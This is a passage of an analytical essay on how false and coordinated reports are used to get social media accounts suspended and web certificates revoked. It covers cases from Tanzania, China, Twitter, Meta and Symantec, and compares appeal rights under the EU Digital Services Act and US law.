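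*Tanzania's Abuse Of US Copyright Law To Silence Critics On Twitter* (Techdirt, 2021) quotes researchers who found plenty of evidence of forgery. One copied post was dated 27 September, four days before the original tweet, but the page's code showed an edit on 2 October. The times of day recorded for publication and editing were only two minutes apart, so the forger had apparently written the page on 2 October and changed the date but not the time. Complaints under several names also gave the same phone number, which did not match the format of Tanzanian numbers.

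Twitter could have spotted the shared number by comparing the complaints. A reviewer who checked them one at a time would have found a web page that seemed older than the tweet.

Twitter suspended Kigogo twice, for a total of 12 days, after more than 300 complaints, according to the BBC's *Tanzania 'using Twitter's copyright policy to silence activists'*. Each complaint relied on forged evidence, but the number of complaints also mattered. American law requires platforms to have a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers, so forged complaints that could each get a tweet removed can together get the account closed.

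The BBC reported that five other prominent accounts were suspended, while the Stanford researchers counted "at least two" suspensions in all. These figures do not necessarily conflict, since the researchers may have counted only suspensions they could tie to the network.

Kigogo could not safely appeal. Menjivar explains in *Warning*, written for the digital rights group Access Now, that anyone who contests a copyright complaint has to give their personal details. Kigogo said Twitter would have passed these to the complainant. Tanzanian officials had publicly said they were looking for the person behind the account, so Kigogo refused to provide the details. The complainants had probably given false names.

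A successful challenge would also have been slow. If the complainant does not sue, the platform waits at least ten days before restoring the material. Even an absurd complaint can therefore keep a post offline until after an election if it is filed in the last ten days before the vote.

Twitter reinstated the accounts after a Tanzanian journalist, Maria Sarungi Tsehai, wrote an open letter to its chief executive. As with the developer's disabled Google account, publicity worked faster than the ordinary process. Kigogo had found that process useless and said it was "like I was dealing with bots not humans".

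Detecting forgeries better would not stop every such complaint. In Nicaragua, a television channel allied with the government complained about independent media that had posted President Daniel Ortega's speeches on YouTube. The channel may well have owned the footage, but Menjivar argues that Nicaraguan law lets anyone republish such speeches in the public interest. YouTube restored the videos when the channel did not sue. A reviewer would have needed to know Nicaraguan copyright law to reject the complaint at the start.

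### China: officials who report like ordinary users

*How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?* (Zhang, Xu and Liu, 2024) draws on three months of observation in the summer of 2022 at a local government office in eastern China that monitors the internet, and on 42 interviews with current and former staff. The office had seven formal employees and had to watch more than 60 platforms for a district of over half a million people.

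National regulators in China can pressure social media companies directly, but this office had no power to order a company to remove anything, so its staff used the same report button as everyone else. Most of what they reported was trivial, such as jokes about the new mayor's clothes, videos of teenagers smoking at school and newlyweds' complaints about house prices.

At first, many of the staff's reports failed because the platforms gave less weight to accounts that often reported others without a valid reason. Opening new accounts on the same phones did not help because the platforms could link them to the old ones. The researchers got an unexpectedly warm welcome and soon learned that the staff hoped to use the researchers' fresh accounts.

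The office got around the problem by setting up a chat group of nearly 100 people, mostly borrowed from other government offices, who reported the same posts at about the same time. They sometimes asked friends and relatives to join in. One officer told the researchers that, with enough reports at once, the companies would skip the review and remove the post. The reason given in the reports did not matter, because "nobody in the social media administrative team cares".

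According to one of the office's weekly summaries, the team reported 301 posts and the platforms removed 286 of them, or 95%. The researchers estimate that this took several thousand individual reports, which would be about ten per post if the total was 3,000. The study gives no comparable figure for suspended accounts.

The evidence of coordination is unusually strong because the researchers watched it happen, but the evidence that the volume of reports caused the removals is weaker. The 95% figure comes from the office's own records, and its staff were under pressure to outperform other districts. Zhang and colleagues also say that the office's connections with the platforms helped mass reporting work, although the office normally saved those connections for emergencies. Even so, staff had achieved little when they reported alone, and it is hard to see why the platforms would otherwise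 have removed so many harmless posts.

The result may not apply to American platforms, because a Chinese company has more reason to fear a complaint about "threatening social stability", even from an apparently ordinary user.

More recent evidence suggests that some Chinese operations are much larger. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who used ChatGPT to edit progress reports on covert operations against critics at home and abroad. The operations appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Their tactics included forging documents and filing abusive reports against dissidents' accounts. Taiwan News adds that operators forged American county court documents to try to get social media accounts taken down, but never fully carried out the plan.

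OpenAI found real online activity that matched some of the tactics the user described. This is good evidence that the operations existed, but it does not show how many dissidents lost their accounts because of false reports.

### Twitter's errors in December 2021

From 30 November 2021, people could ask Twitter to remove photographs and videos of themselves posted without their consent. Twitter made exceptions for public events, journalism and material in the public interest. In the same week that Twitter announced its action against the Tanzanian network, other groups were already exploiting this rule.

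Human Rights First (2021), an advocacy group, found that leaders of an American neo-Nazi party had compiled a list of 48 accounts for their followers to report. The list included journalists, anti-racist activists and researchers who study extremism.

*Twitter's new privacy policy was abused in predictable ways, experts say* (Chambers, 2021) describes the case of Sean Carmitchel, a freelance videographer who filmed protests. The day after the policy took effect, Twitter locked him out of his account over two videos of small public demonstrations. He deleted one video and appealed over the other, and Twitter restored his account and the second video. He did not know who had reported him, but he had screenshots of right-wing accounts urging others to report him. One user claimed to have made more than 50 reports in a day.

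The Vibes' *Twitter admits 'errors' in days-old policy after far-right abuse* (2021) reports that Twitter blocked Gwen Snyder, a researcher in Philadelphia, over photographs from 2019 that she said showed a political candidate at a far-right march. She deleted the photographs instead of appealing. Chad Loder, an activist in Los Angeles, said Twitter would not restore their account unless they deleted pictures of people at newsworthy public events.

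Twitter admitted that it had received "a significant amount of coordinated and malicious reports" and that its enforcement teams had made "several errors". This is the clearest evidence in any of these cases that false reporting succeeded, because the company that made the decisions acknowledged the mistakes. But "several" is imprecise, and Twitter did not tell Chambers how many requests it had received.

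Human review did not prevent the errors. Twitter said it would review reported media before acting, and it blamed the mistakes on its own teams. The attackers also didn't need to forge anything, because a picture of a protester shows someone who may not have agreed to appear in it. A reviewer has to notice that the protest was a public event.

Twitter said it had corrected the errors, but Carmitchel's video stayed deleted. Snyder's case would not appear in an overturn rate because she never appealed. When a platform offers to restore an account if the user deletes a post, an attacker can get the post removed even if the suspension lasts only an hour.

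### Does the number of reports matter?

Instagram and other platforms tell users that the number of reports does not determine whether something is removed. This can be misleading even if reviewers apply the same standard every time.

Suppose a platform has no report threshold and a person reviews every report, wrongly upholding 1% of false ones. An innocent user who faces one false report has a 1% chance of a wrongful penalty. If attackers report 300 of the user's posts separately, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful penalty is

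1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

On average, three of the reports would succeed. If one wrongful penalty locks the account, the user will almost certainly lose access for a while. But the mistakes may not be independent, because a reviewer who recognises the campaign might reject all of the reports.

But if all 300 reports concern the same post and the platform reviews it only once, the risk is still 1%. So the platforms' statement is most plausible when extra reports do not open new cases, and least plausible when attackers can report a person's posts one by one, as they did with Kigogo's tweets.

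The documented cases mostly count against the statement. In China, a group succeeded where individuals had failed. At Twitter, coordinated reports led to wrongful penalties despite the promised review. Two prominent targets in Pakistan survived, but this supports the statement only weakly because Facebook may have taken more care with well-known people.

A platform could test the claim with its own records. It could take one random sample of penalties that followed a burst of reports and another of penalties that followed a single report, then have new reviewers judge both without knowing how many people had complained. If the burst cases contained many more mistakes, the number of reports would be affecting decisions, whatever the official policy was.

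*The weaponization of platform governance* (Meisner, 2023) reports interviews with social media creators who had experienced mass reporting. The attacks left them with few sources of help and restricted their access to the platform's own support. Because all the interviewees had been targeted, the study does not show how common such attacks are.

### Defences and their cost to honest reporters

One defence is to give more weight to reports from people whose past reports were accurate. Suppose a reporter's weight is (u + 1) / (n + 2), where n is the number of reports they have made and u is the number the platform upheld. A newcomer has a weight of 0.5, someone with 18 of 20 reports upheld has 0.86, and someone with one of 20 upheld has 0.09. If the platform acts when the weights add up to 5, it takes six of the reliable reporters, ten newcomers or 55 of the unreliable ones.

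This would hamper a small group that keeps using the same accounts, as it did the Chinese office, but ten new accounts would still be enough. If the platform cut a newcomer's weight to 0.1, an attacker would need 50 new accounts. However, five honest people reporting a real threat for the first time would have a combined weight of only 0.5.

That harm is serious because honest reports are already scarce. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) cites survey data in which 86% of social media users knew they could report content. In another survey, only 20% of British internet users had reported the last harmful thing they saw. In *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms* (2025), only a few of the victims interviewed had reported their abuse to the platform. Others often didn't report it because their earlier reports had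 been frustrating.

Successful attackers can also earn high accuracy scores. If the Chinese platforms had counted each of the 286 removals as a correct decision, the people behind them would have had excellent scores. A score is useful only if the platform checks its decisions independently and corrects the score when it finds a mistake. A reporter who is accurate on one subject may also be less accurate on another, because people may judge abuse differently when it involves their own group.

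European Union law requires platforms to give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", which are approved organisations. This helps experts get a quick response but also makes their mistakes more consequential. *There is literally zero funding* (2026) found that platforms' public records contain too little information about the flaggers' work to evaluate it properly or to assess its effects on users' rights. EU law also requires platforms to suspend the reporting rights of people who frequently file plainly unfounded reports.

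Platforms can also look for links between reporters. The shared phone number would have exposed the Tanzanian complaints, and Chinese platforms could tell when several accounts used one phone. A group of 100 people who each use their own phone is harder to detect. But if the same people keep reporting the same posts within minutes of one another, week after week, they are probably coordinating.

Some survey respondents in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) wanted platforms to verify that each report came from a human and had no political agenda. Checking for a human would stop some automated reports, but the Chinese team would have passed easily. Screening for political agendas could block honest reports, since someone who reports a threat against a politician may well have political views.

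People who coordinate their reports may be sincere. Friends of a harassment victim may all report the same abuser, and *Call the (Bot-)Police* describes Instagram users who join forces to report accounts they believe are bots. These volunteers can harm innocent people even when they are sincere. A platform can treat linked reports as a single report and review it on its merits. Attackers then gain little by filing many reports, and the victim's friends still get a review, though perhaps a slower one.

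Menjivar recommends involving humans in cases against human rights activists, who are especially exposed, and giving extra scrutiny to complainants who repeatedly abuse the system. Twitter's errors show that reviewers also need context. They should see related complaints together and, unless there is urgent danger, hear from an account's owner before suspending it.

Deciding who should get this protection is hard. Access Now helped some of the Tanzanian activists get their accounts verified, and Kigogo felt safer afterwards, but less prominent activists may not know whom to ask. An abuser could also have a protected account, and would then have longer to do harm.

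Kigogo wanted Twitter to check the complainants as well, for instance by asking companies that file copyright claims for their legal documents. This would have made the Tanzanian scheme much harder, and established companies could comply easily. An independent photographer whose picture was stolen would need another way to prove their identity.

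## Appeals and penalties for false reports: Meta's bans and the law

On 24 September 2026, Meta shut down the 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts of Jasmine Ault, a Toronto woman. She could reach only AI chatbots when she tried to get them back, according to The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won’t let her talk to a human* (2026). European and American laws offer some protection against wrongful suspensions by letting people contest them and by penalising some false reports. But the procedures are often too slow to save a small business, and the penalties are hard to apply to anonymous attackers.

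### Bans and closed appeals

SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) gives more details from CBC News. Ault stayed up for about 26 hours trying to appeal. Within minutes of pressing the appeal button, she learned that Meta had closed her case and would not let her appeal again. Meta told her only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". She then paid US$14.99 for Meta Verified, a subscription she believed would get her human support, but she got another chatbot, which closed her ticket.

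Nobody outside Meta knows whether this ban was a mistake. Ault suspects that someone tried to hack her account, because she found a record of suspicious logins and Meta's records linked her phone number to someone in India. If a hacker did get in and post something forbidden, Meta may have correctly judged that the post broke its rules but wrongly blamed Ault for it. She can't make that argument without knowing which post or rule was involved.

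*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises similar cases from The New York Times. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers until Meta accused them of fraud in March 2026. Meta refused their appeal after a week and told them, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and wrote to Meta's staff on LinkedIn, but recovered the accounts only after the newspaper intervened.

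Some bans also spread to other accounts. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes how Fran Soza Martínez, a journalist in Berlin, lost the Instagram accounts of his podcast and his equipment rental business because Meta had suspended the Facebook account linked to them. When he followed the appeal link, Meta told him it was reviewing his documents, although he had not sent any. In Brazil, Meta's software classified three job advertisements as fraudulent and suspended a local newspaper's page with 45,000 followers, according to LatAm Journalism Review's *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine*. The newspaper's managers said they had checked the vacancies with the employers.

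More than 500 people complained to the BBC about bans in 2025, and MyJoyOnline reports that Meta frequently reversed the bans that the BBC raised with it. If Meta could see its mistake when a reporter called, a careful review of the user's own appeal should usually have found it too. These stories are better evidence about appeals than about how common wrongful bans are, because people who go to journalists are not a random sample.

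### Meta's error rates and its promise of human review

In January 2025, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that one or two of every ten posts the company removed might have been removed by mistake. Meta's latest figures show a share of slightly under one in ten. Neither estimate covers account bans.

Meta told The New York Times that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations. If the staff wrongly remove 100 posts for every 1,000 they rightly remove, their precision is about 91%. If Meta's percentages apply to those counts, the AI would wrongly remove 87 posts and rightly remove 1,100, which would raise precision to about 93% but still leave about one removal in 14 wrong.

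Meta also pointed out that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. That may be a fair defence of the new tools, but better tools do not help people whom the old ones banned if Meta keeps refusing their appeals.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) lists "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement" among the tasks that its teams of human experts will keep. This is hard to reconcile with Ault's experience. A person may have glanced at her case and closed it, or Meta may not have counted the closure as a final decision on an appeal. Ströbele Romero asked Meta whether it guarantees human oversight of appeals, and Meta did not answer. Meta could settle the matter by publishing the share of ban appeals that a person decides and how long that person typically spends on each.

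Human reviewers check some accounts before Meta bans them. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), announced on 2 December, describes an Instagram account that two users had reported for hateful conduct. A human reviewer found that its profile picture, which showed leaders of Romania's fascist Iron Guard, broke a different rule, the one on dangerous organisations. Meta then permanently disabled the account, and the owner did not appeal. The reviewer evidently looked at the picture instead of accepting the label on the reports. The case also shows that two reports can be enough to start a process that ends in a permanent ban.

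The Oversight Board chose this case after Meta referred it. When the Board decided its first account case earlier in 2026, it said it had no authority under its rules to hear appeals from users who had lost their accounts. Someone like Ault could send the Board a public comment but could not ask it to decide her case.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

A user in the European Union has more options. Under Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a service that restricts someone's content or account must give "clear and specific" reasons. Meta told Ströbele Romero that it gives such reasons, but she found that it often says only that the user has broken a rule, without saying which one.

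Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. If the complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. The article, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform must make them "not solely on the basis of automated means". A chatbot that closes a case by itself would not satisfy this rule. It is less clear whether an employee could satisfy it by approving hundreds of the software's recommendations at once.

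In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Without these, a human reviewer has only the information the software had. Platforms that break the Digital Services Act (DSA) risk fines of up to 6% of global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

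Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The platform must engage in good faith but does not have to follow the body's decision. Article 23 requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing notices or complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones.

The duties do not all cover the same services:

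| Article | Duty | Services covered | People it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Give reasons | All hosting services, including web hosts and cloud storage | Users who face a restriction |
| 20 | Handle complaints under staff supervision | Online platforms, except small companies | Those users, and people whose notices the platform rejected |
| 21 | Engage with a dispute body | Online platforms, except small companies | Those users, and people whose notices the platform rejected |
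| 23 | Stop processing notices and complaints from frequent abusers | Online platforms, except small companies | Targets of false notices |

The law defines an online platform as a hosting service that spreads users' content to the public. Private photo backups and rented servers generally fall outside that definition. A European father in Mark's position, or a European company in Railway's, would therefore be entitled to reasons but might have no right to file an internal complaint or go to a dispute body. Domain registrars do not normally count as hosts, so the owner of a suspended domain gets none of these protections from them.

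### Dispute bodies without the evidence

Article 21 has worked for some users. In March 2025, a Romanian user asked Appeals Centre Europe to review a TikTok suspension for hate speech. TikTok supplied the post in May. The Centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok carried out the decision.

Most people who contest a suspension never get that far. The Centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but platforms usually do not provide it. Some say they can't find it, and others send the user's profile description, which is little help. Meta supplied relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 account cases, or about 2%, according to MyJoyOnline.

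If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may decide in the user's favour by default, but the platform can ignore that decision too. The Centre does not receive consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions, so the number of accounts restored is unknown.

The Centre also cannot take disputes about hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright or child sexual abuse material, which excludes some of the people with the most to lose. It would have turned Rodney away on two of these grounds even if she had lived in Europe, and it would have turned the Tanzanian activists away on one. Other certified bodies may accept some of these disputes, but users first have to find one that does.

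### How American copyright law restores a post

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act gives the user a more definite timetable. When a platform removes a post after a copyright complaint, the user can send a counter-notice. In it, the user must identify the post, give their name, address and telephone number, and accept the jurisdiction of an American federal court. They must also state under penalty of perjury that they believe in good faith that the removal was a mistake.

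The platform forwards the counter-notice to the complainant. Unless the complainant sues, the platform has to restore the post between 10 and 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, or it loses the law's protection if the user sues over the removal. The platform does not have to judge who is right. An honest user facing a baseless complaint can usually get the post back in two or three weeks.

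The procedure helps only people who can safely identify themselves, which Kigogo could not do. It also covers the post, not the account. If a platform has closed an account for repeated infringement, a counter-notice may undermine the grounds for the closure, but the law sets no deadline for reopening the account.

### Why false reporters rarely face penalties

European and American law both try to deter false reports. Article 23 takes away the reporter's access to the reporting system, while the American law lets the victim sue for damages.

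To apply Article 23, a platform must consider how many unfounded notices someone has filed, what share of their notices were unfounded, how serious the abuse was and, where possible, what they intended. These criteria protect an honest person who makes an occasional mistake, but they also protect a well-organised group, because if 100 people each file one false notice against the same activist, none of them has done so frequently. A person who uses a new account for each notice may also look like a first-time reporter.

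Article 23 has a second gap. It covers formal notices about illegal content and complaints about the platform's decisions, but it does not clearly cover someone who uses the ordinary report button to say that a post breaks the platform's own rules. An attacker who wants to avoid Article 23 can therefore accuse the target of breaking those rules instead of the law. This may matter a great deal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms. The figure does not measure the gap exactly, because many of those decisions began with software and not with a report.

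Platforms must publish how often they use Article 23, with separate counts for unfounded notices and unfounded complaints. A low count could mean either that few people file false reports or that the platform does not look for them.

Under American copyright law, anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a complaint or a counter-notice is liable for the resulting damages, including legal fees. The word "knowingly" makes this hard to prove. In *Lenz v. Universal Music*, a mother sued over the removal of a short video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. The appeals court ruled that a copyright owner must consider whether the use is lawful before complaining, but that an honest belief is enough, even if unreasonable. Lenz got her video back within weeks in 2007, but the lawsuit was not settled until 2018.

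A forged complaint is easier to prove false than an unreasonable one, but the victim has to find the forger. In 2015, a California court awarded about $25,000 to the company behind WordPress.com and a student journalist over a false copyright complaint. The defendant was in Britain and never appeared in court. The Tanzanian complainants used several names and one suspicious phone number, so Kigogo's lawyers would have had very little to identify them with.

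The law also requires more of the accused user than of the accuser. The complainant swears under penalty of perjury only that they are authorised to act for the copyright owner, while the user must swear under the same penalty that the removal was a mistake. A more balanced rule would require the complainant to swear to the facts that make the post an infringement, such as the date of the original work. Anonymous forgers might still lie, but companies with assets to lose would have a reason to check those facts.

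### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

The Take It Down Act, which became American law in May 2025, covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly carry users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a statement that the requester believes in good faith that it was published without consent.

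Speed matters because people can copy an image thousands of times in a day, so removing it later may achieve little. The victim also has a much stronger claim to a fast response than a company protecting a trademark. But the Act gives the person who posted the image no counter-notice procedure and sets no specific penalty for false requests. It protects platforms that remove a lawful image in good faith, while the FTC can act against those that fail to remove an unlawful one.

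These incentives favour removal even when a request is probably false. Suppose a wrongful removal costs the platform $50 in complaints and lost business, and wrongly refusing a request costs it $50,000 in penalties. By the W / (W + H) rule, a platform that counts only its own costs should remove the image once the request has more than a 0.1% chance of being valid. The figures are invented, but the real costs are probably also very unequal.

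A reviewer can quickly reject a request about a photograph of a protest, because it is not an intimate image. A false request about an adult performer's video is much harder to reject, because the video does not show whether the performer agreed to its publication. A competitor or harasser could exploit this by pretending to act for the performer. The Act requires only the removal of the image, which limits the damage, but if a platform also adds a strike each time, several false requests could lead to a suspension.

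### What a business loses while it waits

Small businesses have waited far longer than any of these laws is meant to allow. A Calgary DJ, Talon Doak, told CTV News that Meta had disabled his business account over alleged child exploitation. Meta said his appeal would take one to two days, but about 130 days later he was still waiting. CTV News (2026) also reported that Jennifer Gaskell, an Ontario travel agent who found many of her clients on Instagram, lost her account in the summer of 2025 and still did not have it back in February 2026.

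Consider a business that loses $200 for every day its account is down:

| Procedure | Time | Income lost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal, as Meta described it to Doak | 1–2 days | $200–$400 | A decision |
| The Hansons' appeal | 7 days | $1,400 | Refusal |
| Copyright counter-notice | 14–20 days | $2,800–$4,000 | The post returns unless the complainant sues |
| Appeals Centre Europe, average | 65 days | $13,000 | A non-binding decision |
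| Doak's wait | 130 days | $26,000 | No decision yet |

If the business has $6,000 in savings, it runs out of money on day 30. A counter-notice could save it if the business sends one promptly and the problem is a single post. A decision from Appeals Centre Europe would, on average, arrive five weeks too late, even if the platform complied immediately.

Losses may also continue after the account returns. PRAZZLE Arts, an artists' platform run from Hamburg, lost its Instagram page, and its founder told Ströbele Romero that festivals had begun to ask whether the platform was stable. Some stopped replying, and restoring the page would not automatically bring them back.

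Compensation could in principle make up for a slow appeal. The Digital Services Act lets users claim compensation for damage that a platform causes by breaking the Act. But a platform can follow the required procedure and still make a mistake, and the account owner would then need another legal ground for a claim. A business that has closed may also be unable to afford a lawsuit.

A cheaper remedy would be to limit what the business loses during the appeal. A platform could block new offers from an account suspected of fraud but let its owner read messages, download contacts and show customers another way to get in touch. If the account was hijacked, the platform should first verify the owner's identity to avoid giving the contacts to the hijacker.

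### Why platforms want speed and secrecy

Platforms have good reason not to explain their enforcement decisions in full. If a service tells a scammer that it banned an account for sending 50 messages an hour, the scammer will keep the next account below that limit. The Digital Services Act partly allows for this, since it does not require platforms to give reasons for removing deceptive commercial content posted in bulk.

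But a platform can usually name the rule and show the user the post without revealing how its software found it. Ault would then have known whether the accusation concerned a photograph, a message or something a hacker had done. The conflict is greater when the evidence is the account's behaviour, as with suspected bots. In those cases the platform could keep its signals secret and offer the owner another way to prove their innocence, such as an identity check.

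The case for quick action is also strong. In the Oversight Board's first account case, Meta did not promptly review posts that showed a journalist's face under a bullseye. She had to use her contacts at the company to get them taken down, and the Board said the delay exposed her to "intolerable risk". Giving the account holder several days to respond before hiding the posts would have added to that delay. Meta could have hidden them immediately and then let him contest the permanent ban.

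Easier appeals also create opportunities for criminals. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) says that better tools raised the success rate for recovering hacked accounts by more than 30% in the United States and Canada. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to Constantin. Someone who convincingly pretends to own an account can use the support system to take it. This is a reason to have trained staff handle disputed cases, though they can be fooled too.

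Binding deadlines would be the hardest change for platforms to accept. Such a rule might require a platform to restore an account whenever it failed to send the dispute body the evidence within 30 days. In the few suspension cases that Appeals Centre Europe could judge on their content, it agreed with the platform 65% of the time. If the other cases are similar, the rule would restore nearly two rightly suspended accounts for every wrongly suspended one. Some of those accounts could be dangerous, so the rule would need an exception for threats and child abuse. In other cases, the platform could keep an abuser out by sending the dispute body the post that justified the ban.

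## Revoking machine credentials on false evidence

In *How I tricked Symantec with a Fake Private Key*, the security researcher Hanno Böck (2017) describes sending two companies forged evidence that certificates for his own test websites were no longer safe. Comodo noticed a problem, but Symantec revoked the certificate. A single multiplication would have exposed the forgery. Most accusations against a machine are harder to check, so researchers who design networks with no central authority have studied how much damage false accusers can do when nobody can verify their claims.

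### Certificates and the 24-hour rule

A web certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular domain. A certificate authority checks who controls the domain and signs the certificate, while the website's server keeps the matching private key secret. When a browser connects, the server uses the private key to prove that the certificate is its own. Someone who steals the key and can divert the site's traffic can pose as the site and read visitors' passwords. The remedy is revocation, which means declaring a credential invalid so that other systems stop accepting it.

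The deadlines come from the *Latest Baseline Requirements* of the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary organisation of certificate authorities and browser makers. Under the version that took effect in June 2026, an authority that obtains evidence of a compromised private key must revoke the certificate within 24 hours, because a thief can use the key until the certificate is revoked. If the evidence shows that someone misused the certificate, the authority should revoke it within 24 hours but may take up to five days. Anyone can report a problem, and the authority then has 24 hours to investigate and send preliminary findings to the reporter and the certificate's owner.

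Under the rules, an authority must not list a certificate as suspended, and it can't remove a revocation from its records until the certificate has expired. An owner whose certificate is revoked by mistake therefore needs a new one. Software can often replace it within minutes, but a site whose owner installs certificates by hand could be unreachable for much longer.

Owners sometimes have their certificates revoked even when nobody suspects them of anything. SSL.com's *Compliance Update* (2026) explains that the company had to revoke and reissue certificates in April 2026 because it had not done its domain checks exactly as prescribed. The checks had given the expected results, and there was no sign of a compromised key.

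Revocation also takes time to spread. HAN and Gable's *Revocation method is missing by subCA* (2026), an exchange on a Mozilla mailing list, points out that programs may reuse a saved answer about a certificate's status until that answer expires. The Forum lets these answers last up to ten days. A thief may therefore be able to keep using a stolen certificate for a while after it is revoked, and the owner of a wrongly revoked one may lose some visitors later than others.

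### How the forgery worked

Böck registered two domains without revealing his identity and ordered free test certificates for them, one from Comodo and one from Symantec's RapidSSL brand. He made a fake private key for each and posted both on Pastebin, a site for sharing text. To make his reports look less suspicious, he searched Pastebin for real private keys that other people had exposed. He found seven for Comodo certificates and three for Symantec certificates, and reported the fakes along with them.

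The certificates used RSA, a common type of cryptography. An RSA public key contains a very large number, N, the product of two secret prime numbers, p and q. A private key file normally contains N as well as p and q. Symantec found that the N in the file matched the N in the certificate. But a certificate is public, so anyone can copy its N into a file.

Suppose the certificate's N is 3,233, which is 53 × 61. A forger who doesn't know those primes writes 3,233 in the file and adds two primes from another key, 47 and 59. The file's N matches the certificate's, but 47 × 59 is 2,773, so the file is a fake. A real N has hundreds of digits, and an ordinary forger can't feasibly factor it.

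Symantec could also have detected the fake private key by signing a random message with it and checking the signature against the certificate's public key.

Symantec treated the certificate's owner little better than Meta treated the people it banned. Böck, who owned the certificate under his other identity, first received an email saying that Symantec could not process his order, then one about a "cancellation request". Neither mentioned a leaked key. He then told Symantec, under his real name, that the key was faulty. When he later asked, as the owner, why he had lost the certificate, support staff still replied that the private key had been compromised.

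SecurityWeek quotes Symantec's response to the published test. The company admitted that its comparison was incomplete, said it had corrected the procedure immediately, and promised to review how it communicated with owners. It also said it knew of no other customer affected by the flaw. Customers could hardly have reported such a mistake if they had received the same vague emails, but Symantec could have rechecked the keys behind its past revocations.

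The same mistake was widespread. Almost all the guides Böck found for matching a private key to a certificate compared only the public parts, including one from Comodo, whose staff had caught his forgery. A function in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, had the same limitation, which its documentation listed as a bug. According to comments under Böck's post, the website SSLShopper corrected its key checker, Comodo seemed to have updated its guide, and the documentation for the PHP programming language gained a warning.

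### Stricter rules for reporting a stolen key

Industry rules later addressed both of Symantec's failures. In September 2018, the CA/Browser Forum (2018) adopted a rule requiring certificate authorities to send their findings to the certificate's owner as well as the reporter within 24 hours. An owner like Böck's alter ego should now learn what the accusation is and be able to point out that the key is fake.

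From May 2021, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, required certificate authorities to clearly specify how people may demonstrate that a private key is compromised. A compliance complaint by agwa-bugs, in *Amazon Trust Services*, quotes the rule. Mozilla's Ben Wilson had argued that it would make compromises easier to report and reduce delays in revocation. It should also make the evidence harder to forge, provided the methods an authority lists are sound.

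An owner orders a certificate by sending a certificate signing request, a file signed with the private key. According to a CA/Browser Forum policy on revocation reasons, this file alone does not prove that an accuser asking for revocation has the key. The likely reason is that other people may have a copy of an old signing request. A signature on a fresh message avoids this problem because the accuser can't have copied it.

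The neatest solution is to require each revocation request to include proof that the sender is authorised to make it. ACME, a protocol that lets software order and revoke certificates automatically, accepts requests signed with the certificate's own private key. *Revocation via ACME using pre-signed artifact* quotes the part of the standard that requires the server to verify that the signing key is authorised before revoking a certificate. A stranger without the key can't make a valid request, however convincing their explanation.

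### What a proof can and can't establish

A proof of possession is much stronger than a complaint because its value doesn't depend on who sends it. A valid signature from an anonymous sender is as good as one from a police officer, and 300 fake keys prove no more than one. A correct test also has a false positive rate of practically zero, so its precision stays high even if compromised keys are extremely rare. The remaining risk is that the authority tests the wrong thing, as Symantec did.

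When a complaint can't be settled by calculation, the CA/Browser Forum tells certificate authorities to consider who is complaining and the number of reports received in choosing a revocation date. Both can be informative, but an attacker can impersonate an official or send more reports.

An accuser can supply valid proof and still have bad motives. In February 2018, the certificate seller Trustico asked DigiCert, a certificate authority, to revoke a large number of certificates that Trustico said were compromised. DigiCert asked for evidence, and Trustico's chief executive emailed it about 20,000 private keys (DigiCert, 2018). DigiCert then had to revoke the certificates within 24 hours, and it warned each owner by email.

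Trustico made its own accusation true by sending the keys. Someone who steals a website's key could likewise take the site down by publishing it. The owner would be innocent, but the certificate would be unsafe, so the authority would be right to revoke it.

Under the CA/Browser Forum's policy, an authority that receives valid proof that a key is compromised must revoke every certificate containing that key, even if they belong to different customers. Authorities must also refuse new certificates for a key once someone has reported it as compromised through the proper procedure, according to the rules quoted in an email discussion involving Clint. This does little lasting harm because an owner can generate a new key in seconds, whereas Mark, the father whom Google suspended, could not replace ten years of email.

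Many kinds of misconduct leave no evidence that everyone can check. Clulow and Moore, in *Suicide for the Common Good*, separate them by who can verify the evidence, using examples from networks of small wireless devices:

| Misconduct | Best evidence | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
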